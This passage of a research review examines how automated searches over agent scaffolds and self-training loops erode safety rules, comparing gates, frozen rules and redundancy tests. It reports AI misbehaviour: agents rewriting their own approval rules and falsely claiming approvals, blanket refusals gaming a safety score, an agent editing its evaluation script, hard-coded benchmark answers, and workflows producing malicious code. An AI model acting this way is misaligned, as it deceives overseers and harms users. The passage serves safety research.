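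A three-step limit is artificial, and an engineer might reasonably loosen the rules under it. To test a more natural penalty for asking permission, So and colleagues also ran a version with four steps, enough to obey every rule, in which the owner failed to reply on some tickets. An agent that waited for permission failed those tickets, while one that deleted without asking passed them. When asking lowered task success by 0, 3.3, 8.3, 15.0 and 31.7 percentage points, 0, 0, 1, 6 and 4 of the six loops, respectively, lost protection under the paired test. Under the greedy gate, between three and five loops lost protection at every level, including zero.

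The batch size determines how much a rule must lower the score before the paired test removes it. The table shows how many loops out of six ended unprotected.

| Cost of asking the owner | 20 tasks | 40 tasks | 120 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 points | – | 0 | 5 |
| 8.3 points | – | 1 | 5 |
| 15.0 points | 0 | 6 | – |

If asking lowers the score by 15 points, a child that no longer asks should win about three tasks out of 20 and six out of 40. The paired test needs at least five wins, so all six scaffolds kept their protection with 20-task batches and lost it with 40-task batches. Before running the loops, So and colleagues had used a simulation to predict that protection would fail when asking lowered the score by about 20 points for 20 tasks, 9 for 40 and 3 for 120. The 120-task results are less exact than the others because those batches repeated tasks from a pool of 60. Counting each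 task once would have reversed four of the ten accepted deletions.

Larger batches are the usual remedy for noisy scores, but here they made the search better at finding and deleting safeguards that lowered the score only slightly. Small batches block these deletions only because they make the search reject most small changes, including the useful ones.

Adding a safeguard partway through a search creates a further problem if the search keeps an archive of earlier designs. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* points out that the archived designs' scores predate the safeguard and can keep unsafe designs in the search unless someone retests them. If the safeguard lowers task success, the old designs will even score higher than those that comply with it, and a selection rule that favors high scores will choose the old designs as parents more often.

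### What a change of model reveals

A scaffold may stay in use after the model it was developed with is replaced, for instance when a provider updates the model or an operator switches to a cheaper one. So and colleagues took the final scaffolds from the 27 AppWorld loops and ran them with other models. They compared only scaffolds that were still protected under DeepSeek, to separate lost margin from harm that was already visible.

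With Qwen3-30B, scaffolds from the non-paired gates misused credentials in 30 percent of runs, compared with 0.4 percent for scaffolds from the paired gate. The misuse rate of the scaffold that had kept only the match rule rose from 2.5 to 57.5 percent. DeepSeek needed only one of the two strongest rules, so a search with DeepSeek could delete either one. Qwen3-30B relies mainly on the owner labels. It misused credentials in 2 of 200 runs when the scaffold had the labels and at least one other rule, in 9 of 40 with the labels alone, and in 89 of 200 without the labels.

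Qwen3-30B misused stray credentials more often under scaffolds that lacked the rules, and a weak model getting stuck does not explain the difference. The model ran out of steps in most runs under every scaffold, including the original, but the difference appeared both in those runs and in the ones that ended earlier.

The effect was much smaller with capable models. The gap between the two groups of scaffolds was 16 percentage points with Qwen3-8B but 2.5 with both Luna and Sol. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B each solve about 5 percent of ordinary AppWorld tasks, so few operators would choose them for this work. The margin measured with DeepSeek predicted harm under Qwen3-30B only roughly (a rank correlation of 0.65), because it counts rules regardless of which ones the new model follows.

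*Masked Erosion* is also limited to two environments, each with one kind of harm and four written rules, and 393 of its 411 loops used planted deletions. So and colleagues recorded 177 predictions before running the relevant tests. Of these, 113 held, 49 failed, 9 held in part and 6 could not be decided. Of the 14 tests behind the main claims, seven held, and none of the misses reversed a claim. The account of drift in AppWorld is weaker than these results suggest, because they formulated it only after a selection effect they had predicted there failed to appear in a second sample.

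### Edits that leave every rule in place

A search can also undermine a safeguard without changing its text. When So and colleagues ran the prompt optimizer GEPA three times on the AppWorld scaffold, they scored only task success. They split the scaffold into four parts that GEPA could rewrite: the header of the notes, the template for each note, the credential rules and a set of tips. All three final scaffolds kept the credential rules word for word, and none caused any misuse with DeepSeek.

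In two of the scaffolds, however, GEPA had turned the note template into an instruction to log in with the stored credentials. DeepSeek still obeyed the rules that overrode this instruction. Qwen3-30B misused credentials in 2 of 40 runs with one of these scaffolds and 5 of 40 with the other, compared with none of 80 with the starting scaffold. The seven cases came from only a few tasks, and So and colleagues did not test the template separately, so this is an example of the problem rather than an estimate of how often it occurs. A reviewer who checked only the safety rules would have missed the change. A language model that So and colleagues used to flag weakened safeguards did miss it, and marked every rule in both scaffolds as intact.

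A workflow search changed behavior more, with no safety text involved. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) used AFlow to improve a coding workflow over 20 rounds on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, stayed the same. The starting workflow called it once, while the best one found had it write three solutions, then choose among them in an "ensemble" step. Accuracy on the validation problems rose from 81.6 to 93.3 percent.

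Shao and colleagues then gave both workflows requests for malicious code. The refusal rate fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent, and the share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 54.4 to 83.1 percent. In one case the ensemble step chose code that communicated with an attacker's server over code that only printed messages to simulate an attack, apparently because the chosen code was more complete.

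Repeated attempts may explain much of the drop in refusals. If the model refuses 36.3 percent of the time and the three answers are independent, all three will be refusals only 4.8 percent of the time. An ensemble step that always preferred an answer to a refusal would then bring the refusal rate close to the observed 5.6 percent. The answers are probably not fully independent, because a model tends to treat the same request in the same way each time, and the prompts in the new workflow may also have discouraged refusals. Either way, HumanEval contains no request that an agent should refuse, so a step that treats refusals as failed attempts does not lower the score on it.

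This safeguard came from the model's own training and was weak, since the starting workflow refused only about a third of the requests. An instruction telling the ensemble step to avoid unsafe solutions raised refusals to 13.1 percent, still far below the starting level. The experiment used a single search, so it can't show how often AFlow would find a workflow with this effect. Other parts of a scaffold can also change how often a model refuses. When Shao and colleagues let a coding agent with a different model collect lessons from three rounds of bug repair, its refusal rate on the malicious requests fell from 99.4 to 54.4 percent.

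### Changes that do harm only together

Two edits can each pass a safety test and still be unsafe together. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, give the example of one update that adds Bob to an authorized group and another that adds a bank account to the records the group may open. Bob gains access to the account only if the scaffold contains both updates.

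To look for such cases, they generated updates to memory, prompts, skills and tools with published methods, including GEPA for prompts. For each pair of updates to different parts of the scaffold, they ran the same request with neither update, with each one alone, and with both. A pair was eligible if the original scaffold was safe and each update alone kept it safe and preserved task performance. They counted a failure only if the violation appeared with both updates and the record of the run showed that it depended on their combination. They tested combinations of three updates in the same way, requiring all smaller combinations to be safe.

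| Benchmark | Unsafe pairs | Unsafe triples |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, banking tasks | 22 of 157 | 15 of 138 |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 of 11 | – |
| Agent Security Bench | 19 of 1,243 | 3 of 578 |

These rates depend heavily on how the researchers built the pairs. The 157 AgentDojo cases all come from 60 versions of one banking request, combined with one memory update, nine prompt updates and one tool. One bad combination could therefore account for several failures. Zhang and colleagues say they did not aim to estimate how common such failures are in deployed systems. All the experiments used one model, Qwen3-32B.

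A masked deletion has the same logical structure as the case of Bob and the bank account. Deleting either the owner labels or the match rule alone is safe, but deleting both takes the scaffold over the threshold. The four-configuration test would expose the problem in both cases, but the number of combinations grows quickly. With ten versions each of the memory, prompts and tools, there are 300 pairs and 1,000 triples of versions from different parts, and one more version of any part adds another 120 combinations.

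### Loss without planted deletions

So and colleagues also let DeepSeek write its own edits to the AppWorld scaffold, and how often these weakened a safety rule depended on what they asked for. When they asked DeepSeek only to add tips, none of its 40 proposals weakened a rule. A model judge found a weakened rule in 8 of 50 proposals when they asked for a rewrite of the whole text, 11 of 50 when they asked DeepSeek to merge and tidy the instructions, and 12 of 50 when they asked it to make the scaffold cheaper. The judge may have overcounted. So and colleagues checked three of its findings for each of these kinds of edit and confirmed one for rewriting, two for tidying and all three for cost.

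In the eighteen full loops that included the request to make the scaffold cheaper, 14 percent of candidates weakened a rule that was intact in their parent. The gate accepted such a candidate in 7.8 percent of rounds. In 3.1 percent of rounds, it accepted one that weakened the owner labels or the match rule, each of which was sufficient alone. The proposer usually narrowed a rule and rarely deleted one. For example, it rewrote the account check to apply only if a note's owner was uncertain or clearly someone else, so the agent checked only when it already suspected a problem. With this version as the only rule, the agent misused credentials in 63 percent of trap tasks, compared with 38 percent with the original.

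Many of these edits brought real benefits. The gates accepted ten edits to safety text, seven of which relaxed a check. Together, the ten raised success on fresh tasks by 7.5 percentage points on average. All three loops with the greedy gate ended with weaker safety text, while neither of the two with the paired test did. None of the final scaffolds misused credentials when run with DeepSeek, but with Qwen3-30B, the scaffolds from the greedy gate misused them in 8.3 percent of runs.

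Repeated editing can weaken safeguards even where no gate selects for a score. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) describes 96 chains of edits that GPT-4o made to code. Some revisions removed input checks. Even when the prompts explicitly asked for stronger security, the rate of degradation was 28.6 percent. The edits were to ordinary code, not scaffolds, but a proposer that edits a scaffold does the same kind of work.

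*SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on agents that change their own scaffolds. Its agent is a personal assistant with 89 files of a fictional user's email, calendar, financial and health records. The agent first does five ordinary tasks, during which it may update its instructions, memory or tools in response to feedback. It then takes five safety tests with updates switched off. A second agent, which never updates itself, takes the same tests.

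Some of the updates weakened safeguards directly. One agent wrote itself the rule "Approval needed → Assume standard delegation thresholds", and later drafted an email to a vendor that described internal approvals as complete. Another created a tool that removed sensitive details only on request, although it should have removed them by default. In each case, the change made an earlier task easier to complete.

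Das and colleagues repeatedly rewrote the tasks to find cases where only the self-updating agent would fail. In the final tests, the self-updating agents failed on safety in 316 of 720 cases and the others in none, but because of this selection, those results are a poor measure of how often such failures occur. Across every version of the tasks they tried, the self-updating agents failed in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32 percent) and the others in 833 of 3,435 (24 percent). This comparison is fairer, but it may still exaggerate the difference, since the rewriting aimed to produce it.

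Das and colleagues attribute a failure to self-updating if the agent without updates stayed safe and a model judge traced the failure to an earlier update. Comparing the agents with and without updates tests the effect of all the updates together. The researchers note that showing a particular rule or tool was responsible would require a copy of the agent that differed only in that item. The evidence linking a failure to an individual update is the judge's reading of the records.

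Agents that turn completed tasks into reusable skills can also save harmful procedures, as Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Practice Makes Unsafe*. In their example, a user asks for a Git hook (a script that runs automatically during work on a code project) that sends local settings files to an outside address, and the agent saves this as its standard method. A later request for ordinary hooks produces the same leak. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method saved unsafe skills, and 15 carried the harm into new, harmless tasks. But nine of the 21 tasks in each sequence were malicious, so the agents learned the behavior from harmful requests rather than developing it on their own.

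Across the studies, a rise in task performance is no evidence that safeguards have survived. AFlow's workflow became more accurate as it refused less, and the assistants in SEABench completed 47.2 percent of the final tasks after updating themselves, compared with 35.7 percent without updates. Learning raised performance on harmless tasks in 15 of Mao and colleagues' 21 combinations and raised harm on malicious tasks in 17. None of the studies estimates how often searches in actual use lose a safeguard. The closest figure is the 7.8 percent of rounds in the unplanted loops, which comes from one model, one scaffold and a proposer told to cut costs.

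Losing a rule also matters only if the model would behave unsafely without it. In a simulated shop, So and colleagues deleted the written policy telling the agent to ask before changing an order, and DeepSeek still asked before all 136 changes. A search could remove such a rule without any test detecting it, and this would do harm only if someone later ran the scaffold with a model that does not ask by default.

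## Scoring safety or putting it out of the search's reach

An engineer who wants safeguards to survive a search can score safety along with task success, so that a design loses points for dropping a safeguard. Robeyns and colleagues suggest this for SICA, whose agents would have to pass safety tests before making the next edit. The engineer can also keep safeguards where the search cannot edit them, as Xu recommends. Xu's own sandboxes, network limits and scan for cheating were outside the editable scaffold.

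### Breeding for safety and for harm

*AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) added a safety score to a quality-diversity search, which keeps good examples of many kinds of design. The search starts from the seven hand-designed scaffolds used in Meta Agent Search. The scaffolds run on GPT-4o mini, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposes new ones.

1. The program scores each new scaffold on a capability benchmark and on a set of prompts that try to elicit harmful answers. A model judge decides which answers are safe.
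2. It turns each scaffold's name and code into a list of 12 numbers and groups scaffolds with similar lists into clusters.
3. Within each cluster it finds the Pareto frontier for the two scores.
4. It draws one or two scaffolds from these frontiers, and the proposer modifies the one or combines the two. Each generation adds ten scaffolds.

The search has three modes. "Blue" mode rewards capability and safety, "red" rewards capability and unsafe answers, and the third rewards capability alone. The table shows blue mode's results on held-out questions after 20 generations. The first three rows are the scaffolds that Rosser and Foerster judged best overall, and the last row is the scaffold with the highest safety score.

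| Benchmark | Best starting capability | Capability | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 78.0 | 62.0 | 86.0 | 83.6 |
| Multi-subject test | 81.6 | 84.0 | 84.4 | 76.0 |
| Graduate-level science | 32.4 | 36.8 | 49.2 | 86.8 |
| Graduate-level science, highest safety | 32.4 | 31.2 | 95.2 | 49.6 |

Rosser and Foerster report an average safety gain of 79.4 percent, with capability maintained or improved. That is a gain of about 32 points over the safest starting scaffold, which scored 40.8. The capability claim does not hold for reading comprehension, where the chosen scaffold did worse than six of the seven starting scaffolds.

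The last row is a case of evaluator gaming. Rosser and Foerster found that some scaffolds answered "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" to any question outside their domain. These refusals counted as safe, and the scaffolds lost little capability because they still answered the science questions. The starting scaffolds scored 85 to 87 on helpfulness, so the drop to 49.6 revealed the gaming. But the search did not optimize for helpfulness, so Rosser and Foerster had to exclude such scaffolds afterward.

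In red mode, the most harmful scaffold gave unsafe answers to 81.6 percent of prompts after ten generations, compared with 76.8 percent for the worst starting scaffold. Rosser and Foerster conclude that unsafe scaffolds are easier to find than safe ones. The evidence is weak because the confidence intervals overlap and blue mode changed safety much more. The safety measurements also look unstable. One starting scaffold gave safe answers to 18.0 percent of prompts in the blue experiment and, by the inverted score, 53.6 percent in the red one.

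Safety scores rose slightly when the search rewarded capability alone, so a property doesn't have to decline just because the search doesn't score it. However, the starting scaffolds organized reasoning and had no written safety rules for the search to delete.

### Separate objectives and a perfect score

In *Harmony Harness*, Yu and colleagues score generated code on functionality (it passes its unit tests) and security (it blocks a known exploit). Their gate depends only on a design's largest weighted shortfall, so a gain in one score cannot make up for a large loss in the other. The table gives security scores from SecRepoBench, with 30 tasks in each column. The tasks in the last column involve crash types that did not occur in the search.

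| Search | Search tasks | New crash types |
|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold | 56.7% | 46.7% |
| Meta-Harness, functionality only | 60.0% | 43.3% |
| Meta-Harness, security only | 70.0% | 50.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, one combined score | 76.7% | 46.7% |
| Harmony Harness | 93.3% | 66.7% |

The Darwin Gödel Machine gained 20 points on the search tasks but none on new crash types. Some of its agents had hard-coded details of the search tasks' bugs, including one that assumed every bug was an out-of-bounds read in text decoding. Harmony Harness gained 36.6 points on the search tasks and 20 on new crash types, where 20 points is about six tasks in 30.

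Harmony Harness also separates general edits from benchmark-specific ones and plans a workflow for each task. With both features held fixed, a weighted sum of the two objectives reached only 73.3 percent security on the search tasks, so the acceptance rule seems to matter. A gate with a minimum security level reached 60.0 percent. Such a gate does not reward improvements in security above the minimum.

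In another version of the search, the proposer could read the grader's raw error output, and the gate accepted any child that passed at least as many functional tests as its parent. The resulting scaffold scored 100 percent on both functionality and security, on tasks where the starting scaffold had achieved both together only 46.7 percent of the time. Yu and colleagues inspected the records and found that the code was not secure. They say none of the measured security transferred, though they give no held-out score for this scaffold.

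The gate in that run did not test security, so the perfect security score probably came from what the proposer wrote after reading the errors. The scoring files were also out of reach, because each evaluation ran in an isolated container and the program restored the grader and tests after every edit. When Yu and colleagues switched these protections off, the agent edited the evaluation script and scored 100 percent on everything. The protections prevent that kind of tampering, but they cannot stop a proposer from fitting designs to the grader's answers. Yu and colleagues conclude that any acceptance rule needs to be checked against held-out safety tests, much as private grading checks task performance.

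### Accepting an edit only if safety improves

Qu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *SHE*, use a search to improve the safeguards themselves. The editable scaffold has four parts: a system prompt, a bank of safety rules, a memory of unresolved failures, and a policy on tool use. GPT-5.5 reads records of unsafe runs, decides which part was responsible and proposes a limited edit. It also screens edits for needless restrictions and superficial gains. If H is the current scaffold and H′ the edited one, the gate accepts H′ only when

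S(H′) > S(H) and U(H′) ≥ U(H)

where S is the safety score and U is utility, the agent's success at its tasks. A scaffold that refused everything would fail the second condition.

The search ran for 20 rounds on 15 tasks, each in a normal version and under five kinds of attack. The table shows results on 185 other tasks from the same benchmark, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent.

| Scaffold | Attacks that succeeded | Unsafe behavior without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
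|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 34.6% | 42.9% | 38.7% |
| Starting safeguards | 8.6% | 25.7% | 33.5% |
| After the search | 5.5% | 19.8% | 47.6% |

Most of the protection against attacks came from the safeguards Qu and colleagues started with. The search contributed more to utility, which those safeguards had reduced. GPT-5.5 both proposed the edits and judged these runs, so some edits may suit its own standards. On AgentHarm, a separate benchmark with a different judge, the harm score fell from 19.8 to 9.8 percent, which eases that concern.

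A safety score also reflects its benchmark's definition of safe. In one task, a user asks the agent to download the best note-taking app. The benchmark counts installing an app for the user as unsafe, so the search added a rule that allows recommendations and blocks installation. Some users would consider that a loss of function.

### What a safety score cannot detect

A safety score cannot detect a masked deletion, because another safeguard still prevents the harm. To show this, So and colleagues reran the decision to accept or reject each deletion recorded in their AppWorld loops, using the change in task success minus λ times the change in harm. With λ = 20, the gate accepted 17 percent of deletions that left a protected scaffold unprotected, down from 42 percent without the penalty. It still accepted 56 percent of masked deletions, compared with 57 percent without it.

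More testing gave a similar result. One gate took each candidate that had passed the greedy rule, ran it twice on 60 trap tasks, and rejected it if it caused new harm or exceeded the 5 percent limit. All six loops stayed protected, but five ended with a margin of 1, so one more deletion could expose them. Their final scaffolds misused credentials in 21 percent of runs with the weaker Qwen3-30B. But in a version of OpsSim where each rule alone blocked one kind of harm, the same gate rejected all 23 deletions that the greedy gate would have accepted.

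### Freezing the safety text

So and colleagues also tried preventing the search from changing the safeguards. In four loops, DeepSeek could rewrite the AppWorld scaffold to make it cheaper, but the program reset the owner labels and credential rules to the parent scaffold's wording before each test. All four final scaffolds kept their rules. They solved 72.5 percent of ordinary held-out tasks, compared with 60.0 percent for greedy loops without the reset and 40.0 percent for the starting scaffold. They never misused credentials with DeepSeek, and did so in 1.9 percent of runs with Qwen3-30B. With so few loops, the higher success rate may be luck, but there is no sign that resetting the text hindered the search.

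In three-step OpsSim, where the full set of rules sharply lowered task success, So and colleagues froze only the rule to ask the owner before deleting, which was enough protection by itself. All six loops stayed protected while the search removed other rules that lowered task success. The final scaffolds solved 94.6 percent of ordinary tickets, about 5 percentage points less than those from the greedy gate. The approach requires knowing in advance which rule is sufficient, and a scaffold that relies on one rule has no protection if that rule fails.

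Freezing the safeguards also prevents the search from improving them. SHE's gains came from rewriting safeguards, and some of GEPA's rewrites in AppWorld made the credential rules stricter. An engineer could first improve the safeguards using a gate like SHE's, then freeze them while a second search optimizes for task success.

### Testing with one safeguard removed

Another gate tested by So and colleagues leaves the safeguards editable but checks for redundancy directly. It first applies the greedy rule. If the edit changed any safety text, the program then makes a copy of the new scaffold for each safeguard, with that safeguard missing, and runs each copy on 30 trap tasks. For a scaffold with safeguards T, the gate requires

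h(T without s) ≤ 0.05 for every safeguard s in T

where h is the rate of harm. If the scaffold is itself protected and the measurements are exact, passing this test means a margin of at least 2.

In AppWorld, none of six loops ended unprotected, compared with five of six under the greedy gate, and task success was about the same. But 30 runs give an imprecise estimate, so a copy that causes harm 10 percent of the time still passes 18 percent of tests. Four of the six final scaffolds had a margin of 1. The six loops needed 1,228 extra runs.

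In three-step OpsSim, the gate retained three of the four rules, which kept every loop protected. The final scaffolds solved 64.6 percent of ordinary tickets, about 35 points less than those from the greedy gate, which solved all of them. But the original scaffold, with all four rules, solved only 27 percent.

The gate removes whole rules and does not examine their wording. When DeepSeek wrote its own edits, all three loops let the match rule weaken. Running the test copies on Qwen3-30B made the gate stricter. It then accepted no deletions in AppWorld, and the final scaffolds caused no misuse with either model. This approach works only if the engineer can guess what kind of model will use the scaffold later.

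### Wording and behavior

The main objection to freezing safety text is that it preserves the wording without protecting the agent's behavior. One of the four frozen AppWorld scaffolds kept its account check word for word but gained a tip, outside the frozen section, that discouraged "extra profile/account checks". GEPA's rewritten note template had a similar effect. The AFlow workflow that made a model refuse fewer malicious requests had no safety text to freeze.

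So and colleagues suggest locking every instruction about credentials, accounts or identity, wherever it appears. That would have caught both the tip and the template, but someone still has to decide which instructions count. A model can help review edits. In a replay of the loops where DeepSeek wrote its own edits, a model judge would have blocked all seven accepted edits that relaxed a check and allowed the three that did not. The judge did badly on GEPA's edits. It flagged 17 rewrites of the credential rules, only two of which relaxed a check, and missed the harmful template.

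A more direct approach is to test behavior, as Satyam Kumar and co-workers proposed in 2026 with *semantic floors*. According to So and colleagues, these test whether an edited safety check still behaves like a reference version, not just whether it is present. For example, a tester could give the original and edited account checks the same mismatched accounts and see whether both stop the agent. Such a test allows harmless rewording and can catch a rule that no longer works.

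However, a semantic floor does not preserve redundancy. In calculations for the AppWorld loops, So and colleagues modeled the floor as a requirement that each new scaffold stay protected. With DeepSeek, the scaffold never became unprotected, but its margin settled at 1. The expected rate of misuse with Qwen3-30B was 34 percent by round 64.

The strongest protection is to enforce a rule in software outside the scaffold. In the simulated shop that So and colleagues used, the tool interface requires authentication, so the requirement remains even if the written instruction to authenticate is deleted. A login service could likewise reject another user's credentials whatever the agent's prompt contains. But the rule must be precise enough to program, and the agent can still do harm through actions the interface permits.

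An external check that blocks every harmful action during the search can also hide the loss of a scaffold's own safety rules, because scaffolds with and without them look equally safe. Anyone who later runs a scaffold that has lost its rules without the check could have no protection. Testing the scaffold without the check, in a sandbox where mistakes do no damage, would reveal the loss.

### The remedies compared

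| Remedy | What it protects | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety as a separate objective | Measured safety on the search tasks | Blanket refusals, designs fitted to the tests, lost redundancy | Safety tests for every design; sometimes capability |
| Accept only if safety rises and utility does not fall | Both measured scores | Harms outside the tests; redundant rules dropped along with a useful edit | Rejects edits that only raise utility |
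| Large harm test for each design | Safety with the current model | Lost redundancy | 120 runs per design in AppWorld |
| Frozen safety text | The wording of chosen rules | Other text that changes behavior; safeguards nobody wrote down | Blocks better rules; about 5 points of success in OpsSim with one rule frozen |
| Test with each safeguard removed | Redundancy | Weakened wording; borderline cases in small tests | 30 runs per safeguard; 35 points of success in three-step OpsSim |
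| Semantic floor | The behavior of an edited check | Lost redundancy | A reference version and tests after each edit |
| Enforcement outside the scaffold | Rules that software can apply, with any model | Harm through permitted actions; erosion inside the scaffold | Engineering work; some useful actions blocked |

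## Self-improvement loops that change the model's weights

Some safeguards, such as a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, come from training rather than from the scaffold or the software around it. A loop that retrains the model can weaken this tendency without changing any text an engineer might have frozen. In the two best-known early loops of this kind, the model produces its own training material. One loop has the model grade that material, while the other uses a test with known answers.

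### A model that grades its own answers

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, started from Llama 2 70B, a model with public weights. They first trained it on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of grading answers, chosen because the grades agreed with human rankings. They then ran two rounds of the following loop.

1. A separate, fixed model writes new instructions.
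2. The current model writes four answers to each one.
3. The same model grades each answer from 0 to 5, with one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It grades every answer three times, and the program takes the average.
4. The program pairs the best answer with the worst, drops ties, and trains the model to prefer the best.

The training method in step 4 is direct preference optimization, which minimizes

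−log σ( β · [ log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) ] )

Here y⁺ is the winning answer and y⁻ the losing one. π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, π₀ is that probability before the round began, and β (here 0.1) controls how strongly the model is held to its starting point. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training makes the winner more likely relative to the loser. Because the formula compares whole answers, it also favors any other traits that winning answers tend to share. In Sober's terms, there is selection for the traits that led the judge to choose the winners, and selection of all the traits that came with them.

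GPT-4 compared the model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo on 805 instructions. The model won 9.9 percent of these comparisons before the loop, 15.4 percent after one round and 20.4 percent after two. The researchers also preferred the later versions in blind comparisons on 50 instructions.

The model also became a slightly better judge. Its agreement with humans about which of two answers was better rose from 78.7 to 81.7 percent. Yuan and colleagues describe this as a virtuous circle, in which a better judge produces better training data. But the initial grading examples, which were based on human rankings, had already raised agreement from 65.1 to 78.7 percent, so most of the improvement came from human judgments. The loop also relied on Llama 2-Chat to write the instructions and on Anthropic's Claude 2 to compare successive versions during training, which helped decide when to stop.

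### Length, saturation and narrowing

By the end of the loop, the average answer was 2.3 times as long as at the start. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers tend to get higher ratings, so some of the gain in GPT-4's comparisons may reflect length. This bias is fairly easy to correct once someone notices it. When *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) repeated the self-rewarding loop with length control, answers stayed about the same length over four rounds.

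Those runs lasted long enough for the judge to stop improving. Its agreement with humans was 63.0 percent in the first round, then 64.1, 60.2 and 61.5. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* also tested a version in which the model judges its own judgments. Agreement was higher in that version from the second round on. It also peaked in that round, at 66.6 percent, and ended at 63.0. Yuan and colleagues had expected the improvement to level off eventually.

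The gains were also uneven. Mathematics and reasoning improved little, and *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addresses this by having the model grade individual steps of a solution. Some skills outside the training material declined. Between the first and last versions, accuracy fell from 57.5 to 53.1 percent on a set of hard science questions and from 35.5 to 31.9 percent on factual questions. Scores on a broad knowledge test did not change.

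Self-reward can also narrow the range of answers a model gives. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyzes a simple form of the loop in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability the model already gives it. If training fits this reward exactly, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1:

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y)²

Suppose a model gives one answer 60 percent of the time and another 40 percent. After three rounds, it gives the first answer 96 percent of the time. This helps if the first answer is right, but the same shift happens if it is wrong. A judge that writes out reasons and a grade, as in Yuan and colleagues' loop, doesn't necessarily favor the most common answer, so this calculation doesn't predict how fast their model's answers would narrow.

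### How reliable the judge must be

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, measured what happens when a model judges its own answers poorly. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer safely, with GPT-5 as the reference judge. At the start, the model's verdicts on its own answers matched GPT-5's 84.8 percent of the time. They then made the model's judging less reliable by reversing some of its correct verdicts. The table shows how answer quality, initially 89.9 percent by GPT-5's ratings, changed over three rounds.

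| Initial agreement with GPT-5 | Change in answer quality |
|---|---|
| 84.8% (no verdicts reversed) | +2.3 points |
| 80.6% | +0.3 |
| 72.1% | −13.3 |
| 17.0% | −78.3 |

A control experiment separated the harm done by wrong verdicts from the harm done by retraining the judge. Both versions had the same first update. After that, one version kept the original judge, and the other used a judge that changed along with the model. At 72.1 percent agreement, quality fell by a further 0.1 points with the original judge and 12.8 points with the changing one. At 17.0 percent agreement, it fell by a further 6.0 and 48.8 points, respectively.

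This is strong evidence that a self-judging loop can amplify its own errors. The level of agreement at which training starts to do harm is less certain, since it was different for a smaller Llama model and would probably differ for other tasks. The errors were random reversals, whereas a consistent bias, such as a preference for long answers, might do less damage to overall quality while teaching the model one bad habit.

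### A model that writes its own lessons

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduces SEAL, a loop with an inner and an outer step. The model reads new material and writes a "self-edit" containing training data, training settings or both. SEAL uses outside tests to grade the model.

In the inner step, the program trains a copy of the model on the self-edit SE, which changes its weights from θ to θ′. It then tests the copy on a task τ that goes with the material. The reward is

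r(SE, τ, θ) = 1 if the training improved performance on τ, and 0 otherwise

The outer step trains the original model to write self-edits with a higher expected reward, using the copies only to score them. Zweiger and colleagues found standard reinforcement learning methods unstable here, so they used a simpler one that samples several self-edits, discards the failures and trains the model on the successes.

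In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B read short encyclopedia passages, wrote down their implications, and then answered questions without seeing the passages. In each round, the program kept the best of five self-edits for each of 50 passages. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly after training on one new passage at a time or on 200 together.

| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
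|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passages only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passages and the model's notes, before the outer loop | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passages and GPT-4.1's notes | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passages and the model's notes, after two rounds | 47.0 | 43.8 |

The model's notes became about as useful as those of the much larger GPT-4.1. They also became more detailed, and asking for longer notes helped about as much.

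The second experiment used puzzles from ARC, the test of inferring rules from colored grids. A model with one billion weights chose how to vary the examples and how long and how fast to train on them. Its self-edits led to a correct solution 72.5 percent of the time, up from 20 percent before the outer loop. These figures come from 40 self-edits on eight puzzles, which were chosen because a human-designed setup could solve them.

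Zweiger and colleagues also trained the model on a series of passages in sequence and retested it on the earlier ones. Its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined as updates accumulated, but did not collapse. The reward depends only on the current passage, so it does not favor self-edits that preserve older knowledge. Zweiger and colleagues suggest penalizing such losses, much as SAGE's gate penalizes scaffold edits that break tasks the agent could already solve.

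### Changing the scaffold and the weights together

By 2026, some loops could change both an agent's scaffold and its model's weights. In *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads complete records of an agent's work and either rewrites its scaffold or starts a round of training, choosing the training method itself. The agent runs on gpt-oss-120b, a model with public weights. In all three experiments, Claude began with the scaffold and switched to training when progress stalled.

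| Task | First scaffold | Best with scaffold changes only | Best with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying criminal charges in Chinese cases | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
| Speeding up a GPU program (1,500 / running time in microseconds) | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 |
| Reducing noise in gene-activity data (score from 0 to 1) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

Hebbar and colleagues conclude that training gives the model domain knowledge that no prompt or scaffold can provide. Their experiments support only the weaker claim that training helped after this particular scaffold search had stalled. They did not test training alone, or using the same extra computation for more scaffold changes.

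The improvement in gene data came from two lines of code that rounded the results to whole numbers and removed negative ones. A person or another proposer could have added those lines to the scaffold. The legal result has a more serious problem. During training, the model wrote programs to classify the cases, and its reward came from running them on the test cases. The 70.1 percent was therefore measured on the same cases that guided training, so part of the gain may not carry over to new cases.

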